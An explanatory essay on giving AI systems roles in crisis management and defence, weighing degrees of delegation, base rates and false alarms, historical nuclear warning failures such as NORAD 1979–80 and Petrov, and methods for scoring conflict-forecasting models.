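# Should AI systems take on roles in crisis management and defence, and when?

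## The roles AI could take and the choice to be made

Governments have begun to give AI systems work in crisis management and defence. Software sorts satellite images, drafts diplomatic texts and marks possible targets on a map. In most of these uses, a person still makes the final decision. The dispute is about how much of the work to hand over, and how soon.

An invented case illustrates most of the difficulties. A neighbouring state has moved a large force to the border and calls it an exercise. An AI system compares satellite images, radio traffic and rail movements with those of earlier exercises, and the government's crisis team receives its one-line assessment that the exercise is probably cover for an attack. If that is right, the team has six hours. It can telephone the neighbour's government, move aircraft out of range, have analysts check the images by hand, or wait. It can also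 call up reserves, but the neighbour will see this and may think it is preparation for a strike. Calling up reserves would then be an escalation, a move by one side that raises the level of threat or violence in a conflict. Nobody on the team built the system or knows whether "probably" means 55% or 95%.

### Three families of role

A role here means a defined task given to an AI system, such as flagging a threat, drafting options or recommending an action. The roles in crisis management and defence fall into three groups.

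Early warning means detecting signs of an attack, a war or another crisis soon enough to act on them, and the border case is an example. One existing product is MetaConstellation, a platform from the American software company Palantir. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes how the platform gathers data from satellites, radars, acoustic detectors, ship-tracking signals and social media posts, and how image-recognition models then pick out vehicles, structures and changes in terrain. Palantir claims it also notifies users automatically when the data meet conditions they have set. An analyst could presumably set one for tanks leaving a garrison. Some warning work has long been partly automatic. The systems that watch for missile launches and feed nuclear command and control, for example, are already semi-automated, according to *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*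 (Agahi, 2026).

Diplomatic support covers preparing for talks, drafting texts and studying the other side's position. At a conference in November 2026, Kirill Dmitriev, a Russian presidential envoy, described how he uses AI for this work. According to *AI assists in preparing for talks*, a report by Russia's state news agency TASS, he said that a user can ask for a draft of a diplomatic agreement and then ask how it could better reflect Russia's position. AzerNEWS's *Dmitriev* reports that he also warned that leaving everything to AI would be "very dangerous for the world". His account is a user's testimonial and does not measure the quality of the drafts. Such tools are large language models, which are AI systems that are trained on text and answer questions, analyse documents and propose actions in ordinary language.

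Military decision support is the broadest of the families. A decision support system is software that gathers, ranks or interprets information, or proposes actions, for a person who decides. Palantir's Maven Smart System is the best-known example. *Как искусственный интеллект меняет правила ведения войны*, an article in the Russian magazine *Expert*, describes how the system combines satellite images, drone video, radar data, radio intercepts and intelligence reports on one platform. Its algorithms recognise military equipment and highlight possible targets on a digital map, and the operator decides whether to strike.

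A single product can span several of these families. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, reviewed a largely American set of military decision support systems and sorted their tasks into awareness, planning and prediction. They found that vendors often sell one tool for all three. A ministry that buys a tool for awareness may therefore also acquire planning and prediction functions without anyone having decided that it should.

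### Four degrees of delegation

A role's family describes what the work is about. Separately, roles differ in how much of the decision goes to the machine. The table applies four degrees of this to the border case.

| Degree | What the system does | What has to happen before the state acts |
|---|---|---|
| Informs | Displays the assessment and the images behind it | The team works out its options and chooses one |
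| Recommends | Ranks the options and puts a call-up of reserves first | The team approves, changes or rejects the proposal |
| Acts unless stopped | Prepares the call-up order and sends it after thirty minutes | Nothing, unless a person steps in |
| Acts alone | Sends the order at once | Nothing; the team learns of it afterwards |

The largest step is from an AI system that recommends an action to one that acts unless someone stops it, because the action then goes ahead when nobody responds. If the telephone line fails or the duty officer is out of the room, a recommendation lapses, but an order on a timer is sent automatically.

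Officials often promise to keep a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve an action. In late 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, announced that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that people must take part in military decisions involving AI, and that advanced systems must not decide on major military operations independently. Sky News Arabia's *تفاهم أميركي صيني.. هل يمنع الآلة من اتخاذ قرار القتل؟* notes that the announcement gave no details of a written agreement, did not define a major operation and included no means of verification. It adds that approval becomes a formality when the officer lacks the time or the independent information to review the recommendation. Such an understanding clearly rules out a system that acts alone in a major operation, but whether it rules out one that acts unless a person stops it depends on what "take part" means.

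Nor is the lowest degree harmless. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, wrote for CNN about an intelligence report that circulated in the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. It placed components of a nuclear weapons programme on a Chinese ship in the Middle East. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* retells the sequence:

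1. An analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot.
2. The system combined open sources with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo.
3. The analyst used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, a format that commanders are accustomed to trusting, and sent it out.
4. Armed personnel prepared to board the ship, and aircraft were already in the air, before officials examined the report closely and discovered the error.

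The story relies on four anonymous sources. CNN could not establish what the cargo was, and the Pentagon did not comment. If the account is right, the software only identified a cargo and formatted a text, and people did everything else.

### Why "AI in defence" is too broad a question

Wood and colleagues argue that researchers and policy-makers should avoid the word "AI" in these debates where possible and name the system they mean. The military uses they survey include intelligence processing, target recommendation, drone swarms, logistics, the development of tactics and office administration. An objection to one of these uses often doesn't apply to another. For example, the fear that a drone will pick the wrong target after losing contact with its operator is serious, but it has no bearing on software that orders spare parts. Decision support systems have also existed since the 1970s,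 when engineers built them on elaborate decision trees, so an opponent of "AI in defence" would have to say whether those early systems count as AI.

In the broadest sense, the choice to use AI in defence has already been made. TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* repeats the Pentagon's statement that more than 1.3 million of its personnel used its GenAI.mil service within five months. Many of those uses were surely clerical. A single decision for or against all of them would not settle what role AI should have in the crisis team's six hours.

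Even within one family, the systems differ considerably. Probasco and colleagues mention a tool that works out from an image which areas are visible from a given point. Its task is narrow, and engineers can test whether the tool performs it correctly. They contrast such tools with early demonstrations of all-purpose assistants, built on large language models, that identify enemy units, analyse intelligence, generate courses of action and send commands to a remote vehicle. Operators will probably use such an assistant for tasks that nobody has tested it on. Performance also depends on the setting. A model that learned to find flooded buildings in images of Houston would not necessarily find them in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different.

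An answerable question therefore names the role, the degree of delegation and the setting. "Should the army use AI?" specifies none of these, but evidence can settle a question such as "Should the crisis team receive, for information only, an automated assessment of exercises on the eastern border, from a system tested on past exercises there?"

### False alarms, misses and base rates

A false alarm is a warning of something that is not happening or does not happen later. If CNN's sources are right, the report about the Chinese ship was a false alarm. A miss is a real event that comes without a warning. A system set to raise a warning on weaker signs will miss fewer attacks but raise more false alarms. Deciding how strong the signs must be is a political judgement about which error is worse, and it should not be left to the software supplier by default.

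How far to trust a warning also depends on the base rate, which is how often the event happens in the cases considered, before any warning is taken into account. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 2% of large border exercises are cover for an attack. The system warns in 90% of the real cases and also, wrongly, in 10% of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 exercises, 20 precede an attack, and the system flags 18 of them. The other 980 are harmless, and it flags 98 of those. The crisis team has then received 116 warnings, of which 18 were right, or about 16%. In general, with base rate *b*, detection rate *d* and false-alarm rate *f*, the chance that a warning is right is

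*bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

If relations with the neighbour have become so bad that 20% of exercises would be cover for an attack, about 69% of the system's warnings would be right, even though its error rates are unchanged. A supplier who quotes only the 90% leaves out the figure the team most needs, which is the share of warnings that are right.

A forecasting system is well calibrated if events it gives a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. Good calibration would give the word "probably" in the border case a meaning. If a well-calibrated system attaches 70% to a warning, about seven in ten such warnings precede an attack. Good calibration is not enough, since a forecaster who answered 2% for every exercise would be well calibrated in the example above but useless. It is also hard to establish for wars, because there are few of them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University,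 lists the scarcity of combat data among the limits on what these systems can predict.

### Three performances to compare

An error rate means little unless it can be compared with that of the alternative. For any role, the performances to measure are those of people alone, the AI system alone, and people working with the system. The human baseline is the measured performance of people and institutions without the system.

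In 2017 the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency tested the first two. A human team and a computer each searched commercial satellite images for Chinese surface-to-air missile sites. Both found 90% of the sites, but the computer took 42 minutes and the people took 80 times as long, according to Fortune (2023), which drew on a book by the Stanford professor Amy Zegart. A team with six hours to work could not wait the 56 hours that the people needed. The test is old, however, and supports only limited conclusions. The detection rate does not show how many false alarms each side raised. A missile site is also a physical object whose presence someone can confirm, unlike a neighbour's intentions. And the figures do not show how well analysts would have done using the computer's results, which is the arrangement most governments have in mind.

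That third performance has to be measured directly because it need not fall between the other two. Analysts may catch the machine's mistakes and do better than either they or the machine would alone. They may also accept its output when other evidence should have raised doubt (automation bias), and do worse than they would have unaided. CSET therefore advises commanders to consider the capabilities and limits of person and machine as a single system in a given context. Measuring the AI's performance alone is still useful, even where nobody intends to let it act alone, because it shows how much people would need to correct.

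None of the three will be perfect, and it is a mistake to demand perfection of one side only. Mackiewicz (2026), in *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations*, lists fabricated outputs, misclassifications and opaque decision processes among the weaknesses of AI, and stress, uncertainty and organisational pressure among those of the people who use it. Some uncertainty will remain whoever does the work. Probasco and colleagues quote a Russian statement about "eliminating uncertainty" and respond with the example of a coin toss. Enough tosses will show that heads comes up half the time, but the next toss is as uncertain as before. Weather forecasters predict reliably only about a week ahead, even with well-understood physical laws and plentiful measurements, and neither is available for predicting an adversary's next move.

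When an AI system informs a decision to use force, its mistakes are also hard to detect afterwards. *Integrators at war* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2026) contrasts this with secret codes. A code's failure can come to light because the enemy acts on the messages it reads, but if a government strikes first because an AI system classified troop movements as preparation for an attack, it is nearly impossible to show later that the classification was wrong. The paper calls perfection an "elusive target" here. Milder responses raise the same problem. If the crisis team calls up reserves and the neighbour's troops go home, either the warning was false or the call-up deterred the attack, and the records may never show which. A handful of past crises is therefore weak evidence for or against a system, and most of the comparison has to come from tests on cases with known outcomes.

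### Whether and when

Whether to give a role to an AI system depends on whether people with the system do better than people without it, counting rare and severe errors as well as average performance. When to do so depends on what has to be in place first and on how much harm delay would do, since people will go on doing the work in the meantime with whatever errors they make now. CSET's conditions include trained and qualified operators, regular certification of the units that use the system, and a record of its failures. Even a system that passes every performance test may come too early for an organisation that has none of these. Governments do not always take the two questions in this order. Probasco and colleagues cite a 2022 Japanese defence plan that set 2027 as the target for accelerating decision-making with AI.

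Advocates of early use argue that AI systems help forces decide faster, and that a state that holds back may fall behind rivals that do not. They also want wide experimentation now. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy, for example, aims to give three million personnel access to leading models, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*.

Advocates of waiting argue that AI systems may produce output faster than people can check it, and that a single error in a crisis may start a war. Critics of AI targeting raised the first concern at a Washington hearing, which Oliverio (2026) covered in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. Those who favour waiting want tests, rules and training to come first, because an organisation that has learned to depend on a system will find it hard to give up.

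## Measure how reliable human institutions are

Governments rarely publish figures on how well their crisis teams perform, and many have probably never calculated them. The available evidence is a scattered record of false alarms, surprise attacks and expert forecasts, which shows a good deal about how people fail but much less about how often they do.

### How to establish the baseline

The baseline has to cover the same task as the proposed AI role. In the border case, the ministry would list every large exercise on that border over the past twenty years, including the many that were forgotten because nothing came of them. For each one, it would look up what its analysts wrote at the time rather than ask them now, because people who know the outcome tend to think they predicted it. The ministry can then count the false alarms and misses, and measure the hours between the first evidence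 and a decision.

In old reports, analysts will often have called an attack "possible" or "unlikely", words too vague to check for calibration. They should start attaching probabilities to their judgements well before the AI system arrives. The ministry should also score a simple rule, such as always calling the exercise harmless. If the base rate of attacks is 2%, that rule is right 98% of the time but catches no attacks, so the raw percentage of correct calls can't serve as a baseline.

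Real attacks are rare, so the ministry can also run drills that mix invented attacks into ordinary reporting. However, people who know they are in a drill may be more alert than usual.

The ministry should measure how reliable the whole institution is. A warning passes through sensors, software, duty officers, checklists and commanders before anyone acts on it, and a later stage may catch an earlier mistake.

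### The false missile alarms

The American missile warning system of 1979 and 1980 comes closest to a record of this kind, because Congress investigated it. Satellites looked for the heat of a rocket motor, and ground radars then tracked the missile. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US and Canadian command, analysed the data and sent the results to the other command posts. Duty officers discussed anything odd in a "missile display conference". If NORAD's commander saw a possible threat, a "threat assessment conference" brought in more senior people. A "missile attack conference" would have brought in the president.

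*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), counts 3,703 routine display conferences in the eighteen months to June 1980. Officers held another 147 to evaluate detections that might have threatened North America. The senators list four threat assessment conferences in the same period, and nobody had ever called a missile attack conference.

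Two of the four conferences concerned real objects. In October 1979 a radar picked up a rocket body that was about to fall out of orbit, and generated a false report of a launch. In March 1980 the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles in a training exercise. According to *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980), a memo by the military assistant to the president's national security adviser, the area that one of them might reach included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The other two conferences concerned attacks that existed only in NORAD's computers.

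On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens falsely showed a mass Soviet attack. Engineers were testing NORAD's computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulation somehow passed into the live warning display. This account comes from *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the National Security Archive's collection of declassified documents with commentary, which corrects press reports that a member of staff had loaded the wrong tape. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

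The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles approaching, while the radars and satellites, which were working normally, showed none. Some of these sensors also sent their data directly to the Pentagon and to Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. Officers there noticed contradictions within sixty seconds. A threat assessment conference then judged the alarm false less than six minutes after it began. In the meantime, ten fighters had taken off, as had the president's airborne command post, though the president was not on board. Both times come from Defence Secretary Harold Brown's report to President Carter, which Odom forwarded in *NORAD False Alarm* (1979).

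At about 2.26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and eighteen seconds later it showed more. Staff telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. The duty controller nevertheless sent the bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles, and later the Pentagon's screens showed submarine-launched missiles too. According to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, launch crews for Minuteman missiles also received preliminary warnings.

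The fault lay in a 46-cent circuit in the equipment that assembled NORAD's outgoing messages. To check that the lines were open, NORAD constantly sent messages in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The circuit replaced some of the zeros with 2s at random. Officers at every command post concluded within minutes that the data were wrong, because the sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that an attack would produce, and different posts saw different attacks. On 6 June engineers ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false attack appeared again. NZPA-Reuter's *Second false 'alert'* reports that each alert lasted three minutes.

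Part of the response continued after the officers reached their conclusion. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference on 3 June mainly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But the procedure for such a conference included preparing the Pacific Command's airborne command post for take-off, and the aircraft took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that the alarm was false.

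Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command of an early-warning bunker south of Moscow when the Soviet satellite system reported an American missile launch, and then four more. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had triggered the false alarm. It came at a bad time. *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2001) recalls that the United States was about to place new missiles in Europe, and that NATO was preparing Able Archer 83, an exercise centred on the use of tactical nuclear weapons.

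Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false. His training had taught him to expect hundreds of missiles, and this alarm showed only five. According to Physics Today, he also doubted the satellite technology. The more reliable ground radars, which would have picked up real missiles some minutes later, showed nothing unusual. He told the BBC in 2013 that it took him 23 minutes to realise that nothing had happened.

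On 25 January 1995, a large scientific rocket launched off the Norwegian coast looked on Russian radar like the first phase of an American nuclear attack. According to the Arms Control Association, President Boris Yeltsin reported that he had activated his mobile nuclear command system in response. The radars had worked correctly. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice never reached the radar crews. By most accounts, officers took about eight minutes to establish that the rocket was flying out to sea.

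In both American cases the correction came from a second source of data that did not pass through the faulty equipment. Adding AI to a warning system could remove this check if the AI merges all the sources into one assessment. In June 1980 the numbers changed senselessly, which helped show that the alarm was false, but a modern system might produce a false picture that is consistent. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) points out that people do not normally know how an AI system reaches its conclusions, and so cannot be certain that its assessment is correct.

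An accident like the one in 1979 could also happen with AI assistants. Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order* describes a scenario in which a military exercise includes a fictional missile strike. One AI assistant summarises the strike, a second turns the summary into a briefing, and a third retrieves the briefing and proposes an urgent response. The label "exercise" is lost along the way, and an officer receives three reports that agree because they all describe the same invented event.

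The officers did better than the organisations around them. Before November 1979, NORAD had asked for a separate computer for tests, but its superiors had refused for lack of funds. Afterwards, the Air Force installed a separate $16 million test facility, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the GAO, the US Congress's auditors. Until June 1980, NORAD could not see what its equipment was transmitting to the other command posts. Engineers then added a display that showed these transmissions and changed the format of the test messages, but the GAO found in 1985 that false events had not stopped.

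### Petrov's judgement and the duty roster

People who want to keep humans in charge of warning systems often cite Petrov, with good reason. He had only minutes to respond to a satellite warning of an attack. He correctly judged it a false alarm by considering what an American first strike would look like, which the software did not account for. A system that forwarded every satellite warning automatically would have sent the Soviet leadership a report of five incoming missiles.

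Petrov's success also depended on who he was. Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) describes him as a software engineer and deputy head of the department of combat algorithms, who spent most of his time refining the warning system's software and also worked regular shifts in the bunker. The system had entered service in late 1982 before it was fully ready, and few people can have been better placed than he was to suspect a fault. He told the BBC that his colleagues were all professional soldiers who had learned to obey orders, and he believed that anyone else on that shift would have raised the alarm.

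If he was right, the institution was much less reliable than its one famous result suggests. Suppose half the officers on the roster would have reported an attack. The bunker would then have had a 50% chance of passing on a false warning after an alarm of this kind, and one correct decision cannot rule that out. The software's answer was wrong on this shift and would have been wrong on every other shift too, so the consistency that advocates of automation can fairly claim for it would not have prevented the error.

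We also don't know what would have happened if Petrov had wrongly reported an attack. He could not launch anything himself. Bruce Blair, a specialist in nuclear command, thought that Soviet leaders with only a couple of minutes to decide would have retaliated. But the Soviet Union had built its forces to survive an attack and strike back afterwards, so its leaders had less reason to act on a satellite warning alone.

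### Warnings that went unheeded

The American duty officers never faced a real attack, so their record doesn't show whether they would have recognised one. An officer who dismissed every alarm without looking would have the same record. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the controllers could have dealt with a real attack that followed stray and erroneous data. Evidence on how institutions handle true warnings has to come from wars that did begin.

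In autumn 1973 Israeli military intelligence could see Egyptian and Syrian forces massing near the front lines. Its senior analysts believed that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft and missiles that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt, so they took the Egyptian build-up for an exercise. King Hussein of Jordan warned Prime Minister Golda Meir in person on 25 September. A well-placed Egyptian source gave a firm warning only on the night before the attack of 6 October, which left Israel a few hours to begin a mobilisation that needed days.

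An earlier false alarm had contributed to this miss. In the spring of 1973, Israel raised its readiness at considerable expense because war seemed near, but no attack came. The episode gave more authority to the intelligence chief, who had thought war unlikely.

On 7 October 2023, Hamas attacked Israel from Gaza and killed about 1,200 people. Ronen Bergman and Adam Goldman reported in the *New York Times* that November that Israeli officials had obtained Hamas's battle plan more than a year earlier. In July 2023 an analyst warned that a Hamas training exercise closely matched the plan, but a colonel dismissed the scenario as imaginary. This case should temper hopes for AI early warning, because a system that spotted the same match would have repeated a warning that officers had already rejected.

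In early 2022, Western intelligence services disagreed about whether Russia would invade Ukraine. The American and British governments warned publicly that an invasion was coming. The French chief of defence staff, Thierry Burkhard, told *Le Monde* shortly after the invasion that French intelligence had expected Russia to choose other options because conquering Ukraine would be so costly. The war did prove costly, but that prospect did not deter President Putin. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the invasion began. Many American officials correctly predicted the invasion but wrongly expected Kyiv to fall within days.

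There is therefore no single human baseline for a question like this. An AI system that matched the French services in January 2022 would have been worse than useless to a government that already had the American assessments. An intelligence service can also be excellent at detecting preparations for war and poor at predicting how the war will go, so a ministry has to score the two tasks separately.

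### Experts' forecasts

The cases so far are all famous, which makes them a biased sample. The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided this problem by collecting forecasts before anyone knew the outcomes. From the mid-1980s to 2003, he collected 82,361 probability estimates from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. Most of his questions, described in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), offered three possible futures: roughly the status quo, more of something (such as economic growth), or less of it. He then scored how well calibrated the answers were and whether people had given higher probabilities to the events that happened.

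The average expert did little better than someone who gave each of the three possible outcomes an equal chance, and worse than simple statistical rules that extended recent trends. About 15% of the events that experts called impossible or nearly so happened, and more than a quarter of those they called certain did not. Specialists were hardly more accurate than well-informed outsiders. Experts who explained the world through one big idea, as the Israeli analysts had in 1973, were the least accurate.

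These figures are the wrong baseline for a crisis team, because Tetlock's experts worked alone, often forecast years ahead, and had little to lose. David Mandel and Alan Barnes found much better results in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (2014), which scored 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports. The forecasts were very well calibrated, and when the analysts erred, they were mostly less confident than their accuracy warranted. Intelligence services may ask easier questions than Tetlock did, or careful review may improve the answers. Anyone who compares an AI forecaster's scores with those of "experts" should specify which experts, and on which questions.

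### Leaders' biases and the case for correcting them

Leaders can make bad decisions even when they have good forecasts. Daniel Kahneman and Jonathan Renshon argued in *Why Hawks Win* (2007) that leaders' errors tend to favour hawks, the advisers who are readier to use force and more suspicious of concessions. They listed the biases uncovered by forty years of psychological research and found that every one favoured the hawks. People blame an opponent's hostile acts on his character rather than the pressures he is under. They overestimate their own side's chances, value an offer less because the enemy made it, and will gamble to avoid a certain loss, which can prolong a losing war.

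Kahneman and Renshon accepted that hawks are sometimes right, as they were in Britain before the Second World War, so a general bias does not show that any particular hawkish decision is mistaken. Another objection is that the research mostly concerns individuals, whereas governments decide in groups whose members can correct one another. Joshua Kertzer and three colleagues tested this in three large experiments, reported in *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (2022), and found that groups were just as biased as individuals, although an experimental group differs from a cabinet. Dominic Johnson raises a different objection in *Strategic Instincts* (2020), arguing that cognitive biases can bring advantages in international politics.

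The warning failures also fit the theory badly. In 1973, 2022 and 2023, the officials who erred had expected the other side not to attack. Overconfidence may have contributed, but if so, it left countries unprepared. A system designed only to restrain hawkish leaders would have made those three errors more likely.

Some advocates of AI think software could compensate for predictable human errors. Senior commanders who advise on going to war rely heavily on intuition, which is fast and often works well in familiar situations but goes wrong in regular ways. While the commander would still make the decision, an AI system could narrow down the options when time is short, help the commander picture how terrain and forces interact, or alert exhausted officials to their own fatigue.

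Proponents of this argument acknowledge that identifying possible benefits does not justify using an AI system, because one must still weigh them against the risks. The software may carry over biases from its training data, and people who defer to it may lose the skill to notice when it fails. Poor human performance is also no evidence that a given system would do better. A reader can accept every benefit and still reasonably conclude that AI should stay out of these decisions.

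### Why the record is hard to score

Basic facts about even the best-documented alarms remain uncertain. According to the Air Force Historical Foundation, NORAD took eight minutes after the test data appeared in November 1979 to assess that no attack was under way. But the State Department told NATO allies, in its *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission* (1979), that all commands had identified the data as false in less than six. The National Security Archive puts the number of missiles on the screens at 1,400, while Robert Gates, later defence secretary, wrote in his memoirs that the national security adviser was told first of 250 missiles and then of 2,200. GAO counts the alarm of 6 June 1980 as a threat assessment conference, but the two senators do not.

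Secrecy and poor record-keeping hide other cases. The public did not learn of another false alert, on 28 May 1980, until the National Security Archive published the documents in 2012. Before June 1980, NORAD did not record false data caused by its own computers and communications equipment. Its spokesmen told the senators that such false data might occur two or three times a year.

People who agree on what happened can still disagree about how reliable an institution was. GAO wrote that the false warnings had "nearly caused an international crisis". Hart and Goldwater considered that the United States had been nowhere near nuclear war in June 1980, and that the system as a whole had worked because people corrected the machine's error. Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist whose criticisms the Archive summarises, replies that the result depended on circumstances. If the Soviet Union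 had been testing missiles at the same moment, or relations had been in crisis, officers might have launched the bombers or done something worse. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* likewise attributes some of the scepticism in November 1979 to low tension. We cannot test how officers would have responded to the same alarm during the Cuban missile crisis.

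What remains is the plain fact that no alarm has led to nuclear war, and statistics can show how much that is worth. Suppose an event has the same chance *p* of happening in each of *n* independent trials. The chance that it never happens is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest *p* that would still leave a clean record 5% of the time, set

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

For small *p* the solution is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If an event has not occurred in *n* trials, the 95% upper bound on its probability is about 3/*n*.

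No state has used a nuclear weapon in war for 81 years. The upper bound on the annual risk is therefore 3/81, or about 3.7%, and at that rate the chance of at least one use within a decade would be roughly 31%. The record is also compatible with a risk close to zero. Lowering the bound to 0.1% a year would take 3,000 years without nuclear use. The calculation also wrongly assumes that the risk is the same every year and independent across years, when 1962 was far more dangerous than 1995 and one crisis can make another more likely.

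Counting more frequent events still leaves much uncertainty. None of the 147 possible threats that American officers evaluated in those eighteen months led to a missile attack conference. By the same rule, the chance of each one leading to a conference could still have been as high as 2%, which would mean two conferences a year at about a hundred evaluations a year. The Pentagon could, however, have measured to the second how long the officers took to resolve each of the 147.

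## Test AI early warning

A ministry that has scored its analysts on twenty years of border exercises can test an AI system on the same cases. It can get a first idea of what to expect from two kinds of forecasting with a public record. Conflict researchers build models that estimate where organised violence will occur and how many people it will kill. Large language models now compete with skilled people at predicting world events of all sorts.

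### Data, target and horizon

The Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), developed by the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University, is a leading public conflict model that produces new forecasts every month. Its main input is the monthly number of conflict deaths, recorded by researchers at Uppsala, in each country and in map squares about 55 kilometres wide. VIEWS also uses data on climate, the economy and political institutions, but these change too slowly to help much in predicting whether next month will be worse than this one. According to *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (von der Maase, 2025), the strongest predictors in the field are still past death counts in one form or another.

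Other systems add news or images. *Introducing a global dataset on conflict forecasts and news topics* describes ConflictForecast, which extracts topics from millions of articles and uses them as predictors. The Economist's *Cloudy, with a chance of revolt* (2026) reports that the University of the German Armed Forces in Munich is building image analysis into a "prediction hub" for the defence ministry. Forecasters who use images from satellites, drones and surveillance cameras look for clues in traffic and in how protesters gather and disperse.

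Designers must also choose what to predict. Some models predict onset, the start of a conflict in a place that was at peace, and others predict the number of deaths. VIEWS forecast about 1,700 battle deaths in Somalia in 2026. That figure may help an aid agency plan, but the war itself was already known. The choice of target also sets the base rate. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025) counts 77 countries, or 40% of the total, with at least one conflict-related death in the year to July 2025. New wars begin far less often, so a system can be very good at predicting which countries will have conflict-related deaths and still fail to predict new wars.

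A forecast's horizon is how far ahead it reaches. VIEWS forecasts up to three years ahead, and CAST, a model from the conflict-monitoring organisation ACLED, up to six months. According to *Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, 2025), models that try to predict where a particular event will happen mostly work over days or weeks. The crisis team in the border case has six hours, and of everything described so far, only the last group covers so short a horizon.

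### How to score the warnings

The Brier score is the usual measure of accuracy for probability forecasts. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave an attack a 70% chance scores 0.09 if the attack happens and 0.49 if it does not.

Precision and recall apply to yes-or-no warnings. Precision is the share of warnings that were right, and recall is the share of real events that the system warned of. Suppose a system warns of five coups, three of them happen, and three more happen without a warning. Its precision is 60% and its recall is 50%.

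As with the border exercises, warnings of new wars are often false because new wars are rare. If 10 wars begin in 1,000 country-months (one country watched for one month), a system that catches 80% of them gives 8 true warnings. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the other 990 country-months, it gives about 50 false warnings, so only about 14% of its warnings are true. Cutting the false flags to 1% leaves about 10 false warnings, so about 45% are true, but the stricter setting would usually also miss some of the 8 wars.

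Whether 14% is good enough depends on how people respond to a warning. There are about 200 countries, so 1,000 country-months cover the whole world for five months, and the system would issue 11 or 12 warnings a month. About six would be false for every true one. Responding to all of them makes sense only if responding to a real war does at least six times as much good as responding to a false alarm does harm. That is probably true if the response is to have an analyst spend a morning on the warning, but it could easily be false if the response is to call up reserves.

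The Brier score hides all this. In the same 1,000 country-months, a forecaster who gives every one a 1% chance of war scores 0.0099. If the first system correctly gives each of its warnings a 14% chance of war, and everything else 0%, it scores about 0.0089. That is hardly better, although the system picked out 8 of the 10 wars. Buyers therefore learn almost nothing from a supplier's claim of a tiny Brier score for a rare event.

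Published precision figures need the same care. The World Resources Institute distributes a forecast of conflicts with at least ten deaths over the next twelve months. According to the notes to its *Conflict Forecast* (2024), half of the conflict predictions are false positives. This 50% precision is not comparable with the 45% above, which was for new wars only, because the forecast covers ongoing conflicts as well as emerging ones.

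### Continuing wars and new ones

PRIO (2025) reports that VIEWS correctly forecast seven of the ten deadliest countries in 2024 and six of the ten in 2023. Wars tend to continue from one year to the next, so reusing the previous year's list would also have worked fairly well. PRIO's announcement doesn't include a score for that baseline.

Von der Maase does give one, for an older version of the model. He compared the 2020 version of VIEWS with a "no-change" forecast, which assumes that the latest pattern of violence continues, and with his own neural network, HydraNet. The test covered Africa from 2016 to 2018. His main measure, average precision, is higher when more of the map squares ranked as riskiest saw violence. A random ranking would score about 0.005. The results for violence involving a state were as follows.

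| Forecast | Average precision (higher is better) | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.13 | 0.007 |
| VIEWS, 2020 version | 0.272 | 0.005 |
| HydraNet | 0.304 | 0.009 |

VIEWS ranked the squares about twice as well as the no-change forecast. HydraNet ranked them best but had the worst Brier score, so a ministry's choice between models would have depended on which measure it used. Roughly one square in 200 had violence in a given month, so a forecast of zero everywhere would also have had a Brier score of about 0.005. HydraNet's forecasts were less accurate further ahead, with average precision for this kind of violence falling from about 0.6 at the start of the three years to below 0.25 at the end.

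Slightly more sophisticated baselines are harder to beat. *From Newswire to Nexus* (2025) uses one based on the spread of recent outcomes in each place, and notes that most entrants in forecasting competitions fail to beat this type of baseline. Two of the paper's models, which use newswire text, had almost twice the baseline's average precision when forecasting one month ahead, so news reports evidently contain information that death counts lack. In *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (2024), however, a forecast of no deaths beat a baseline drawn from the past twelve months on two of three measures when the task was to predict deaths in small map squares.

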